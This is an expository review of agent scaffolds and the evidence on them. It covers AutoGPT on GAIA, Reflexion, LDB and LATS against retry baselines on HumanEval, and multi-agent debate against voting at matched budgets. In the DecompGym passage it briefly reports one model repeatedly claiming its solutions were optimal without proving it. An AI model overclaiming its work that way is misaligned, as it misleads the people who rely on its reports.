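Unlike GPT-4 alone, AutoGPT could search the web, read files and run code, but it got about 22 of the 466 questions right and GPT-4 alone got about 20. AutoGPT solved just one of the 245 questions at Level 2. Mialon and colleagues describe its results as disappointing compared with GPT-4 alone, even at Level 1, although it scored 5 points higher there in their own figures. With 146 questions at Level 1, the margin of error on that difference is about 7 points, so the two may have been equally good. Typing the question into a search engine and reading the first page of results was enough to answer 7.4%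 of the Level 1 questions.

The result for plugins complicates the sceptical reading. Plugins were add-ons that let ChatGPT browse, calculate or read documents. For each question, a person chose either a mode for running code or up to three plugins that seemed suitable, so Mialon and colleagues treat the score as an estimate of what GPT-4 could do with ideal tool selection, not as a reproducible result. Even so, GPT-4 with plugins got about 68 questions right, three times as many as AutoGPT. GPT-4 was capable of more than it achieved in AutoGPT, so the scaffold must be partly responsible for the lower score.

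Mialon and colleagues suspected that the poor result came from AutoGPT's prompts and the settings it used for GPT-4, and said a new evaluation was needed. Unfamiliarity with the software probably doesn't explain the result, because one of them, Craig Swift, came from the AutoGPT project. METR later found that AutoGPT did worse than a basic agent using the same model, which also suggests a fault in the design.

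### The reply that AutoGPT came too early

Defenders of AutoGPT's idea can reply that it failed because the models of its day were too weak. Agents now do much of what its users hoped for in 2023, and GAIA scores show the improvement. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* tests a simple loop with a command line, Python and a web browser, running it three times on each of the 139 public questions at Levels 1 and 2.

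| Agent | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 (2023) | 14.4% | 0.4% |
| Simple loop with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.9% | 31.4% |
| Simple loop with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| Simple loop with Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.0% | 55.8% |
| Simple loop with GPT-5.5 | 81.1% | 76.4% |

The loop had no separate planner, critic or long-term memory, and the models' extended reasoning mode was off. Even Haiku, the weakest of the five models in the study, did far better with this loop than AutoGPT had with GPT-4. Some of the models scored higher still in more structured scaffolds.

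The pattern is similar for scores on all three levels. Princeton University's leaderboard, *GAIA Benchmark*, covers models up to August 2025, and its best agent scored 64.8% on the public questions. *Agent Behavior as Code* (Qi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports 76.4% for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the mid-sized model Sonnet 4.6. The paper's own more elaborate agent, which writes and checks a program for each task, scored 72.7% with the same model, but the difference was not significant.

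These recent figures come from the public questions, whose answers have been online since 2023, while the 2023 figures cover the full set. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) describes a search of one company's agent logs for visits to pages that contain GAIA material. Seven of the runs behind its score on the 165 public questions had reached such pages, and all seven were marked correct. Removing them would lower the score by about 4 points. Contamination could be larger, because a log search can't detect answers that a model memorised during training.

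The questions with private answers guard better against this, and scores on them have also risen sharply. On GAIA's official leaderboard, a June 2026 entry by the company CustomGPT.ai scored 93.4% on the private test. Its scores on the three levels were 97.9%, 91.8% and 87.8%, each equal to or above the human score from 2023. The maintainers have closed the leaderboard for the public questions because it was "no longer informative".

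That entry combines GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, a model specialised in mathematics and a small model for directing tools, which is close to AutoGPT's original picture of a manager delegating to other AIs. In *CustomGPT.ai Reaches #1 on GAIA with a Provider-Agnostic Agent Harness* (2026), the company presents the result as a record for scaffolds. It may be right that the design contributed a lot, since an agent using GPT-5 got only 62.8% on Princeton's leaderboard, some 30 points less. But the two agents answered different questions, and the official leaderboard omits running costs and lists only each entry's best run. The entry's name includes "v22", which suggests many earlier versions. A sceptic would want to see GPT-5 tested in a simple loop on the private questions, with the same budget and as many tries.

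The simple loop now answers most of GAIA's easier questions. A new scaffold idea can't explain this, because the loop is older than AutoGPT. The models have changed and so have the tools; current agents have a more capable browser than AutoGPT had. The people who expected language models to carry out long tasks were right, but the written plans, self-criticism and vector memory that distinguished AutoGPT turned out not to be necessary.

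The evidence on AutoGPT can't show whether those parts were useless. Mialon and colleagues did not run GPT-4 in a simple loop, and the 2026 studies did not run AutoGPT's design with a current model. Without those two results, nobody can tell how much of the rise since 2023 comes from better models and how much from dropping a poor scaffold. AutoGPT is also only one design, which became popular before anyone had measured its performance and may have been badly configured. Its failure is good evidence that plans and self-criticism don't make up for a weak model, and that GitHub stars and demonstrations are a poor guide to performance. It is much weaker evidence about scaffolds that developers have tuned to a capable model and a particular kind of task.

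## Whether the gain comes from the design or from extra attempts

Nobody could tell whether AutoGPT's plans and self-criticism helped, because nobody had given GPT-4 the same number of attempts without them. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor and colleagues made that kind of comparison for three later scaffolds, Reflexion, LDB and LATS, which had some of the highest reported scores on HumanEval's 164 short programming problems. Their developers credited reflection, debugging and search, but all three scaffolds also let the model try again after a failure.

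### How Reflexion, LDB and LATS use a failed attempt

A HumanEval problem describes a short Python function for the model to write and usually includes a few example inputs and outputs. A scaffold can run the model's code on these examples, but the score depends on hidden tests.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) has the model write a function and up to six tests for it. If the function fails a test, the model explains what went wrong in a separate call, and the next prompt includes that explanation. The run ends when the code passes the model's own tests or the agent reaches its attempt limit. The method also works outside programming. In the household game ALFWorld, an agent failed to examine a mug under a desk lamp, noted that it should have looked for the lamp first, and succeeded on its second attempt.

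*Debug like a Human* (Zhong, Wang and Shang, 2024) presents LDB, a scaffold that imitates a programmer using a debugger. LDB runs the faulty code on an example it has failed, splits the run into blocks (stretches of code with no branches) and records the variables' values after each block. The model judges whether each block does what the task requires, then rewrites the function. The process can repeat up to ten times. In one example, a function should have rejected lists in which a number appears more than twice, but it rejected lists with any repeated number. LDB traced the error to the block containing that condition.

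LATS, the tree search in Davidson and colleagues' survey, also relies on tests the model writes itself. Kapoor and colleagues let it run for up to eight rounds, adding three candidates each time it expanded the tree.

### Three baselines that only try again

The simplest of Kapoor and colleagues' baselines, "retry", works like this:

1. The scaffold sends the problem to GPT-4 at a temperature of zero.
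2. It runs the resulting code on the examples.
3. If the code passes, the scaffold submits it.
4. If the code fails, the scaffold sends the same prompt again, up to a total of five attempts.

The model gets no information about the failure. Retrying can still help, because GPT-4's answers vary a little even at zero temperature. "Warming" increases that variation by setting the temperature to zero for the first attempt, 0.3 for the next two and 0.5 for the last two. "Escalation" starts with Llama-3 8B, a small open model, and switches to a more expensive model after each failure, first to GPT-3.5, then to Llama-3 70B and then to GPT-4.

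Kapoor and colleagues ran every agent five times on all 164 problems and calculated costs at April 2024 prices. Because three of the original problems lack examples, the team used a version from the LDB project that adds them.

| Agent | Mean accuracy | Lowest and highest run | Cost of all 164 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, one call | 73.9% | 72.0–76.2% | $0.05 |
| GPT-4, one call | 89.6% | 87.8–90.9% | $1.93 |
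| Escalation | 85.0% | 84.1–85.4% | $0.27 |
| Retry, GPT-4 | 92.0% | 91.4–92.7% | $2.51 |
| Warming, GPT-4 | 93.2% | 92.1–93.9% | $2.45 |
| Reflexion, GPT-4 | 87.8% | 86.0–90.9% | $3.90 |
| LDB, GPT-3.5 | 80.2% | 78.7–82.9% | $0.63 |
| LDB, GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 as debugger | 91.0% | 89.0–92.1% | $2.19 |
| LDB, GPT-4 | 93.3% | 92.1–94.5% | $6.36 |
| LATS, GPT-3.5 | 80.4% | 78.7–83.5% | $9.49 |
| LATS, GPT-4 | 88.0% | 82.3–91.5% | $134.50 |

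The best elaborate scaffold, LDB with GPT-4, beat warming by an insignificant 0.1 points, less than one problem, and cost 2.6 times as much. Reflexion cost 1.6 times as much as warming, and LATS cost 55 times as much. Both scored slightly below a single call to GPT-4, though on 164 problems that gap could be noise.

Not every version of LDB fits Kapoor and colleagues' summary that Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming. With GPT-3.5 as the debugger, LDB cost $2.19, 11% less than warming, and scored about two points lower. This version still adds little, because using a single GPT-4 call for each of a random half of the problems and warming for the rest would cost the same and score 91.4%.

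The results are evidence against complex scaffolds, but not against the idea that scaffolds can improve a model after its release. Warming is itself a scaffold, and it solved about six more problems than a single call while costing 27% more. Someone worried about cheap improvements to released models could cite it as an example.

However, one of that side's estimates looks weaker. Davidson and colleagues estimated LATS's compute-equivalent gain at over 10 because GPT-3.5 in LATS had outscored GPT-4. In this experiment, GPT-3.5 in LATS scored nine points lower than a single call to GPT-4 and cost five times as much. OpenAI had updated GPT-4 in the meantime, which may explain part of the reversal.

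Newer models might have seen the HumanEval problems in training, so Kapoor and colleagues repeated the experiment with the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found a similar pattern. Warming scored 90.6% for $3.88, LDB with GPT-4 scored 91.2% for $9.31, and LATS with GPT-4 scored 83.5% for $360. On one problem, LATS with GPT-3.5 was still running after five hours. Kapoor and colleagues also found that the LATS code had marked some wrong solutions as correct, and that many published scores were higher than the best of the five runs they did themselves.

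They knew of no paper that had tested a new scaffold against these baselines on HumanEval. The LDB paper does compare LDB with repeated sampling, using GPT-3.5. Repeated sampling stopped improving after two or three rounds, while LDB kept improving over ten. This suggests that the recorded values helped GPT-3.5 in a way that retries did not. But Zhong and colleagues counted rounds, not cost, and a round of LDB uses more text than a fresh attempt. Escalation, which switches to a stronger model when the weak one fails, also scored five points higher than LDB with GPT-3.5 for less than half the price, so it would have been the better choice on a small budget.

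### The arithmetic of retrying

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, the attempts are independent and a reliable check recognises a success. The agent fails only if all k attempts fail, so its chance of success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

An agent with an even chance of success on each attempt has a 97% chance of solving a task within five attempts. Because it stops at its first success, the average cost is less than five times that of a single attempt. The average number of attempts is (1 − (1 − p)^k)/p, where p is the chance of success on each attempt and k is the maximum number of attempts, which gives 1.9 here.

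GPT-4 scored well below what the formula predicts. With p at 0.896, two independent attempts would solve 98.9% of problems and five would solve over 99.99%, but retry reached only 92.0% and warming 93.2%. Much of the shortfall probably arises because failures are correlated, meaning GPT-4 tends to fail again on problems it has already gotten wrong.

How much extra attempts help depends on how the success rate varies across tasks, which an average doesn't show. If an agent succeeds on each attempt with probability 0.9 for half of the tasks and 0.1 for the other half, five attempts solve nearly all of the easy half and 41% of the hard half, or 70% overall. With a probability of 0.5 on every task, the average would be the same, but five attempts would solve 97%. If the hard half were impossible, the agent could not exceed 50% however often it tried. Real tasks can be close to this. Stroebl,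 Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, generated hundreds of solutions to each HumanEval problem and found that difficulty was strongly bimodal, with many easy problems, many hard ones and few in between.

Agents with tools show the same pattern. The SWE-bench agent that solved 34.4% of tasks on one attempt would have solved 88% at least once in five if its attempts had been independent, but it solved 52.9%. In *VRL-Bench*, Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026) gave an agent up to five attempts at HotPotQA questions. Its score rose from 36% to 50%, compared with the 89% expected if the attempts had been independent. In their experiments on these questions, none of the 157 later attempts that exactly repeated an earlier sequence of actions succeeded, while 59 of the 989 that changed something did. Warming raises the temperature, which makes exact repeats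 less likely, but most changed attempts failed too.

### What imperfect tests do to a retrying agent

Let f be the probability that an attempt produces a wrong answer that passes the check. An agent that submits the first answer to pass can't be right more often than

p/(p + f)

however many attempts it makes. With p at 0.3 and f at 0.1, the ceiling is 75%, whereas with a perfect check the agent would approach 100%. With p at 0.02 and f at 0.08, as might happen on a hard task, the agent will eventually find something that passes, and it will be wrong four times out of five.

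Escalation scored lower than a single call to GPT-4, even though it could call GPT-4 as a last resort. The cheaper models sometimes wrote faulty code that passed the examples, so those tasks never reached GPT-4.

Stroebl and colleagues measured the effect by running solutions that had passed the standard tests against much more thorough tests. One function was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the standard tests because they contained only whole numbers. Weaker models wrote more wrong solutions that passed. Some models' passing solutions were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so those models could not have matched GPT-4o even with unlimited retries.

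A wrong answer can also do harm. Stroebl and colleagues calculated the best number of attempts for four models, assuming that a wrong submission does four times as much harm as a right one does good. The best number was five or fewer for all four models, even if attempts were free, and it falls to zero if wrong answers are harmful enough. An agent solves the easy problems early, so its later attempts go to hard problems, where an answer that passes the check is more likely to be wrong.

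Stroebl and colleagues, who all co-wrote *AI Agents That Matter*, acknowledge that this weakens its case for retrying. But it doesn't strengthen the case for the elaborate scaffolds, which also stop when their tests pass. On HumanEval, only 1.4% of the programs that passed Reflexion's self-written tests were wrong, and Shinn and colleagues reported that Reflexion scored 91%, against 80% for GPT-4 alone. On MBPP, another set of simple Python problems, 16.3% were wrong, and Reflexion scored 77.1%, three points below GPT-4 alone.

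### Whether HumanEval favours retries

HumanEval suits retrying unusually well. Its problems come with tests, and GPT-4 solved nine in ten of the problems with a single call, which left little room for any scaffold to improve the score. Many real tasks have neither advantage. An agent that sends an email or places an order may get only one chance, with nothing to check its work against first. Kapoor and colleagues left open whether reflection and debugging help on harder programming tasks such as those in SWE-bench.

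Some of the developers' own results suggest that the design might add something beyond extra attempts. Shinn and colleagues found that GPT-4 alone solved 60% of 50 hard Rust programming problems. It also solved 60% with tests but no written reflection, 52% with reflection but no tests, and 68% with both. The eight-point gain amounts to four problems. The version without reflection also revised its failed code instead of starting afresh, so it wasn't a baseline of independent retries.

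Zhong and colleagues had GPT-3.5 translate programs from C++ into Python, a task where running the original program produces correct tests. LDB raised the score from 82.3% to 87.7% and helped most on the hardest programs, where the gain was 9.1 points. They didn't report results for plain retries on this task.

Shinn and colleagues also found that retrying without reflection recovered none of the HotPotQA questions their agent had failed at first. This finding has held up less well. Bai and colleagues' agent recovered 14 of 64 failed questions this way, and its final accuracy was 50% without reflections and 49% with them. Bai and colleagues used a different model, GPT-4o mini, which may explain some of the difference.

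### Later comparisons in tool-using agents

In *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?*, Simhadri (2026) counted the tokens used by five agents built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The tests were HotPotQA, FEVER (judging whether Wikipedia supports, refutes or doesn't settle a claim) and GSM8K (school maths problems). The table shows accuracy, with average tokens per task in brackets.

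| Agent | HotPotQA | FEVER | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple loop | 38.3% (9,200) | 62.2% (3,500) | 75.7% (3,700) |
| Simple loop, then one call to revise the answer | 39.2% (12,400) | 63.7% (6,000) | 85.9% (4,800) |
| Vote among three runs | 44.4% (27,800) | 63.3% (10,800) | 79.2% (11,400) |
| Three runs merged by another call | 42.8% (35,400) | 66.7% (15,000) | 87.7% (13,900) |
| Reflexion, up to seven attempts | 46.0% (46,600) | 78.4% (18,700) | 84.7% (5,700) |

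Reflexion scores highest on both tests that depend on looking things up, but the experiment compared each of its answers with the correct one and stopped the agent as soon as it was right, which no real user could do. Simhadri warns that this makes both its accuracy and its cost look better than they would in practice. The advantage matters most on FEVER, which has only three possible answers. Random guessing with seven tries and the same signal to stop would score 94%. The experiment didn't test plain retries with that signal, so it doesn't isolate what the reflections contributed. On HotPotQA, a vote among three runs came within two points of Reflexion without seeing any correct answers and used 40% fewer tokens.

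The revising agent is better evidence that an added step helps. It never saw the correct answers, and it used its extra call only to reread the record of its first attempt. On GSM8K it gained ten points with 28% more tokens, while voting gained less than four points with three times the tokens. On the other two tests, revision added only one or two points. Simhadri's explanation is that an arithmetic mistake is visible in the record but missing evidence is not. This fits the argument that checking can be easier than doing. But the experiment didn't test the model answering directly, so some of the gain may come from fixing errors that the loop itself caused.

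Bai and colleagues included plain retries. They gave agents six attempts at small web-page tasks from the MiniWoB benchmark and at shopping requests from WebShop. Every method shared the same first attempt.

| Model | MiniWoB, retry | MiniWoB, Reflexion | WebShop, retry | WebShop, Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 88.9% | 45% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5% | 85.9% | 39% | 55% |
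| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5% | 81.2% | 50% | 46% |

Reflexion did better than simple retries with two models and worse with the third. Its 16-point lead on WebShop with GPT-5.4 nano is well outside the margin of error, so reflection can improve results more than retries alone. Two later methods that keep an edited file of lessons also had mixed results. Bai and colleagues equalised the number of attempts but not tokens. Writing and rereading reflections uses extra tokens, so a comparison at equal token use would be less favourable to the memory methods.

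A reflection can also keep an agent stuck on the wrong idea. In one shopping task, the agent with reflections failed all six times, while the agent without them tried a different product and succeeded on its second attempt. In ALFWorld, reflection solved 15 games that plain retries missed, but failed 13 that plain retries solved. Withholding the reflections from a random quarter of attempts gave the highest score, 81%, compared with 76% for always showing them and 75% for never showing them, though these differences could be due to chance. Bai and colleagues' own method, VEX², has the model list several strategies after a failure and divide the remaining attempts among them. It beat plain retries in all six settings, and the gain was clear in four. Nobody has compared it with retries that use the same number of tokens.

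### Feedback that identifies the fault

Reflection most clearly beats starting over when the agent learns what was wrong. In *DecompGym*, Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) asked 12 recent models to write programs that solve large planning problems, such as where to open warehouses, by a prescribed mathematical method. Another model read the code to check the method. Of 972 first attempts, 119 failed. One retry with reflection fixed 94 of these, and one fresh start fixed 67. After ten attempts, reflection had fixed 117 and fresh starts had fixed 110.

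The reflecting agent had its failed code and the checker's explanation to work from, while the agent starting fresh had neither. When the explanation identified a fault in the method, the next reflective attempt succeeded in 41 of 44 cases. Reflection repaired 25 of 64 solutions when the feedback was only that the solution wasn't good enough.

Most of reflection's early advantage came from one model, Claude Sonnet 5, which kept calling its solutions optimal without proving that they were. On one problem, it made this mistake in all ten fresh attempts but corrected it after reading the checker's explanation once. If such claims had counted as passes, reflection's lead after one retry would have shrunk from 27 problems to 8. Reflection also used more tokens for nine of the eleven models that Cheng and colleagues could compare.

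Information that helps an agent recover from a failed request can come from the tool instead of the scaffold. *Self-Reflective APIs* (2026) reports a small experiment with ten tasks in which agents could retry a failed request up to five times. They averaged 4.0 to 4.6 retries with generic error messages and 1.3 to 2.0 with structured messages that diagnosed the error.

Extra attempts alone can do almost nothing for a weak model. *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025) tested small open models on repairing failed tool calls. Qwen3-4B repaired 9.6% on its first attempt and only 10.6% within five. Llama-3.1-8B repaired 6.8% within five attempts, and 26.4% after further training in diagnosing and repairing such failures. Prompting a model to correct itself helped much less than this training.

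## Whether several agents beat one at the same budget

Developers can also spend extra model calls on agents that work together. In a multi-agent system, some calls read the output of others, which excludes plain retries and self-consistency. Most experiments use one of these designs:

- In a debate, several agents answer a question separately, read each other's answers and answer again. After one or more such rounds, a vote usually decides.
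- In mixture-of-agents, a first layer of calls proposes answers. Each call in the next layer reads all of them and writes an improved one, and a final call merges the last layer's answers.
- In a planner-worker team, as in the bug-fixing example, one call divides the task among others.

A debate among five agents with two rounds of answers takes ten model calls. If it beats a single call, the gain may come from the agents correcting each other's mistakes, or just from making five attempts instead of one.

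### Separating coordination from extra computation

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, splits a team's lead over a single call into two parts:

team − single call = (B − single call) + (team − B)

Here B is the best score achievable with the same budget if no call uses another's output. The first bracket is the gain from extra computation, called the "sampling effect" when that computation is used for more samples. The second is the coordination effect. Nobody knows B exactly, so in practice researchers substitute the score from a vote among independent samples.

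*Debate or Vote* (2025), by Choi, Zhu and Li, supplies numbers for all three scores. Averaged over 14 pairs of model and benchmark, a single run scored 67.0%, a vote among five samples 74.7% and a debate among five agents 71.5%. In percentage points, with the differences taken before rounding:

4.5 = 7.6 − 3.1

A vote among the five agents' first answers, given before they read each other's, scored an average of 7.6 points above the single run. The discussion then lost 3.1 of those points, so stopping before it would have given a better average score for less money. A paper that compared the debate only with the single run would have reported a gain of 4.5 points without showing that the discussion lowered the score.

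The vote is a fair comparison here even though it used a smaller budget than the team. If a baseline does at least as well as the team on the same budget or less, that rules out a gain from coordination, since a bigger budget could only raise the baseline's score. We can credit the team with a gain only if the baseline used at least as large a budget as the team.

A formula in *PACE* gives the number of independent samples that would use as many tokens as a debate. With K agents and T rounds, in which every agent after the first round also reads the others' latest answers, it is

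k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

where r is the answer's share of the tokens in one sample, prompt included. Five agents and two rounds make ten calls. In the second round each of the five also reads four answers, so the debate costs the equivalent of 10 + 20r samples. If the prompt and the answer are equally long, r is 0.5 and the fair pool is 20 samples. For a short question with a long answer, r might be 0.8 and the pool 26. A debate that beat a vote among five samples, one per agent, would therefore have proved very little. The formula counts a token read the same as a token written, so a pool matched on money would usually be smaller, because providers tend to charge less for input.

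### Nine studies compared with stronger baselines

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also reanalyzed nine published studies, covering 516 multi-agent configurations, and grouped the results by type of baseline. Multi-agent teams scored 4.2 points lower on average than baselines that sampled several answers or matched the teams on some resource, and they did no better in 74% of 474 comparisons. Teams scored lower on average in all eight studies with such baselines. In the ninth, which compared methods along a cost-accuracy curve, teams were ahead by 2.0 points.

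Five of the studies compared teams of agents with both a single call and a sampled baseline. Teams beat the single call in 123 of those comparisons, but in 53 of the 123 they did not beat the sampled baseline. Most of those 53 leads over the single call were small enough to be noise. Teams did not reliably beat even a single call, scoring 3.2 points lower on average, though half of those comparisons came from one paper with unusually poor results for teams.

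The nine studies are not a random sample of the literature. Six began as sceptical audits, and only two matched a resource such as thinking tokens or the number of steps. The studies also differ so much that the next one could well show a gain. On the other hand, one method was 8.9 points ahead of its baselines when its developers introduced it, but 2.4 points behind in a later audit. *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) points out that a team with a higher overall score may still do worse on particular tasks.

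### One agent with the same amount of thinking

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) controlled the budget most directly of the studies in the audit. It limited "thinking tokens", the text a model writes while reasoning, excluding prompts and final answers. A single agent got the whole allowance, while a team split it among its members. The tests were two sets of questions that require combining several facts, and the table shows averages over both sets and four models.

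| Design | 100 thinking tokens | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 29.0% | 41.8% | 42.6% |
| Planner with workers in sequence | 36.4% | 37.9% | 38.7% |
| Planner with workers in parallel | 32.2% | 36.9% | 39.9% |
| Workers with different roles | 36.3% | 38.1% | 42.3% |
| Debate | 37.0% | 38.8% | 42.0% |
| Judge choosing among separate answers | 28.0% | 33.3% | 42.0% |

Most of the teams beat the single agent at 100 tokens, a limit so tight that the models hardly reason. At 1,000 tokens, the single agent beats every team by at least three points. By 10,000 tokens, three of the five teams have almost caught up, so the choice of design matters less with a larger budget. Averaged over Tran and Kiela's six budgets, debate is 0.2 points ahead of the single agent, but only because of its eight-point lead at 100 tokens. The study counts as negative in the *PACE* audit because the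 audit also includes the weaker sequential design.

Debate did lead in some tests. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder set of questions and a 1,000-token limit, it scored 44.4% and the single agent 41.3%. But Gemini models working alone often stopped well short of the limit. With the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, the sequential team wrote about twice as much visible reasoning as the single agent under the same limit. When Tran and Kiela told the single agent to consider different interpretations of the question before answering, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched debate at 2,000 tokens (44.9% against 44.8%), though not at every budget. Some of debate's advantage may therefore come from getting a model that would otherwise stop early to think for longer.

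Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to do at least as well. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can see, and M the messages that members of a team pass on. The argument runs as follows:

1. The team writes its messages from C, so M can't contain any information about Y that C lacks. In symbols, I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M), where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another.
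2. Suppose some rule predicts Y from M. An agent that has C could write the same messages itself and then apply the same rule.
3. The lowest error rate achievable from C is therefore no higher than the lowest achievable from M.

This holds only if the single agent has all the information and uses it perfectly. The messages must also contain no new information, such as the result of a search that only one worker ran. Real models miss things in long prompts, and when the single agent works from an imperfect reading of C, the inequality no longer determines which design should perform better.

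The argument also accounts for information but not for the work of using it. The clues in a sudoku determine the solution, so a hint adds no information, but it can save a solver a great deal of effort. *PACE* includes a similar proof for agents that all see the same prompt. Only experiments can settle whether debate or voting is the better use of a given number of tokens, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi accepts that the proof doesn't do so.

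Tran and Kiela tested the condition about context by damaging the text given to one model, Qwen3-30B. The sequential team did clearly better than the single agent when they replaced 70% of the tokens with random ones, and it also led when they masked 70%. The single agent stayed ahead when they damaged only 30%, and when they added irrelevant sentences, which is closer to what happens in a long prompt. So teams can win when a single agent reads its context badly, but in this experiment the damage had to be severe.

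### A planner, an executor and a critic

Question answering is a poor test of planner-worker teams, which are mainly used for tasks with many actions. *At Equal Inference Cost* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) tested such a team in the household game ALFWorld. A planner set a subgoal every few steps, an executor chose each action, and a critic commented when progress stalled. All three used the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B. An automatic search improved their instructions, limited to the number of model calls that an earlier search had used to improve a single agent's instructions.

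The team solved 76.9% of 134 new games and the single agent 75.4%, a difference of two games. Their budgets were equal only during the search for better instructions. In the new games, the team made 32.2 calls per game and the single agent 18.0, so the team needed about 1.8 times as many calls for nearly the same result. The small sample doesn't rule out a small benefit from using a team, but that benefit would have to justify the extra calls. In WebShop, a simulated shop, the team scored 18.5 out of 100 and the single agent 24.5, though that gap could also be due to chance.

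The search left the planner's and the critic's instructions empty because it found nothing useful to add to the defaults. The planner's advice changed the executor's action only 14% of the time, and the critic's 41%. A 7-billion-parameter model may be too weak to play three roles, and a stronger one might have made better use of them.

### Why two tests on the same benchmark disagree

The only positive study in the *PACE* audit, *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026), is careful. Wunderlich and colleagues tested the open model Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test of many subjects. They tried each method at a range of sizes, up to about 20 times the compute of a single answer with step-by-step reasoning.

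| Method at its best setting | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single answer | 64.3% |
| Self-consistency, 10 samples | 68.7% |
| Debate, 4 agents and 2 rounds | 70.0% |
| Mixture-of-agents, 5 models and 4 layers | 71.4% |

At comparable cost, self-consistency scored 1.3 points below debate and 2.7 points below mixture-of-agents. More samples would probably not have closed the gap, because self-consistency had stopped improving at around ten. Mixture-of-agents was still improving at the largest size tested.

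Each score has a margin of error of about 3 points and is the best of several settings tried on the same questions. Debate and mixture-of-agents have two settings to vary and self-consistency has one, which gives the teams more chances of a lucky high score. In a *PACE* simulation of 20 team designs with no real advantage, picking the best without accounting for the search produced a false gain 24.6% of the time. Wunderlich and colleagues reply that the pattern recurs at neighbouring settings, on a second benchmark and with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

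Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment, which ran Llama 3.1 8B on 250 MMLU-Pro questions, had the opposite result. Five agents debating for three rounds scored 56.7% using about 19,600 tokens per question, while a vote among 16 samples scored 58.1% using about 14,000. Mixture-of-agents scored 7.2 points below a vote with the same budget.

The two debate results are compatible, because the 95% interval for debate in the *PACE* experiment runs from 6.5 points behind the vote to 3.5 points ahead, which includes a lead of 1.3. The mixture-of-agents results do conflict, because the *PACE* interval for that method runs from 11.8 to 2.8 points behind the vote. Model size can't fully explain this conflict, since Wunderlich and colleagues saw mixture-of-agents do well with an 8-billion-parameter model too. The choice of settings may matter more. *PACE* tested one fixed version of each method, while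 Wunderlich and colleagues searched for good settings. They found that mixture-of-agents worked best with one more model than layers, and debate with only two rounds.

The studies also measured the budget differently. Wunderlich and colleagues estimated running time on their hardware, and by their formulas a model takes about a twelfth as long to read a token as to write one. *PACE* counts tokens read and tokens written equally. Measuring by time therefore strongly favours teams, whose members read a lot of each other's text. Which measure is right depends on whether the user rents hardware by the hour or pays by the token. But the difference can't account for the whole disagreement, because the performance of self-consistency in the Wunderlich experiment had already levelled off below that of both kinds of team.

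Other measurements in the *PACE* experiment suggest why debate can fail. All five agents agreed on a wrong answer in 16.4% of debates, compared with 2.4% of the sets of five independent samples. The content of the discussion seems to have contributed little, since accuracy fell only from 56.7% to 55.0% when Sajjadi Mohammadabadi replaced the agents' messages with text from unrelated questions.

Whether discussion raises or lowers accuracy depends on how often agents change their minds in each direction. Suppose that in every round 20% of the agents with a wrong answer switch to the right one, and 10% of those with the right answer switch to a wrong one. Accuracy then moves towards 0.2/(0.2 + 0.1), or about 67%, wherever it began, so a group that starts at 50% improves and one that starts at 80% gets worse. This would help explain why Kim, Gu and colleagues, whose study is also in the audit,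 found that teamwork stops helping once a single agent can solve around 45% of the tasks.

### Splitting a proof into subgoals

Some tasks divide into parts that a computer can check separately. *WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues, 2026) asked models to write a program and prove it correct in the proof language Lean. The sequential agent wrote an attempt, read Lean's error messages and revised. The multi-agent version instead extracted each statement that still needed a proof and sent it to a separate agent. If one of those agents judged its statement impossible to prove, the scaffold revised the program and kept the proofs that still applied.

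| Model | Verina: sequential | Verina: subgoals | Clever: sequential | Clever: subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64.6% | 57.7% | 53.8% | 46.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.6% | 57.7% | 32.8% | 34.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.3% | 51.9% | 59.6% | 41.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.1% | 66.7% | 62.1% | 57.8% |

Splitting the work among several agents helped only Gemini 3 Pro, by one or two points on each benchmark. With the other three models, the sequential agent won by 4 to 19 points, even though the limits favoured the team. The team could use up to 1,024 turns per task (128 agents with 8 turns each), while the sequential agent could use up to 512 (16 independent attempts of 32 turns each).

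The team made better use of very large budgets. For GPT-5 on Clever, Gloeckle and colleagues compared continuing one run with starting a second, independent run. With sequential runs, starting again was better after only 22 model calls, but with the team, continuing a single run was better up to about 1,200 calls, because the agents could build on proofs already finished. With Claude Opus 4.5, the team also used 357 subagents to verify Heapsort, a sorting algorithm that textbooks treat as hard to prove correct. People had first divided the algorithm into three parts and specified what each should do, and models had failed without that help. Gloeckle and colleagues call their evidence on scaling "anecdotal", and they don't report a sequential run on the three parts with the same budget.

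### When several agents should help

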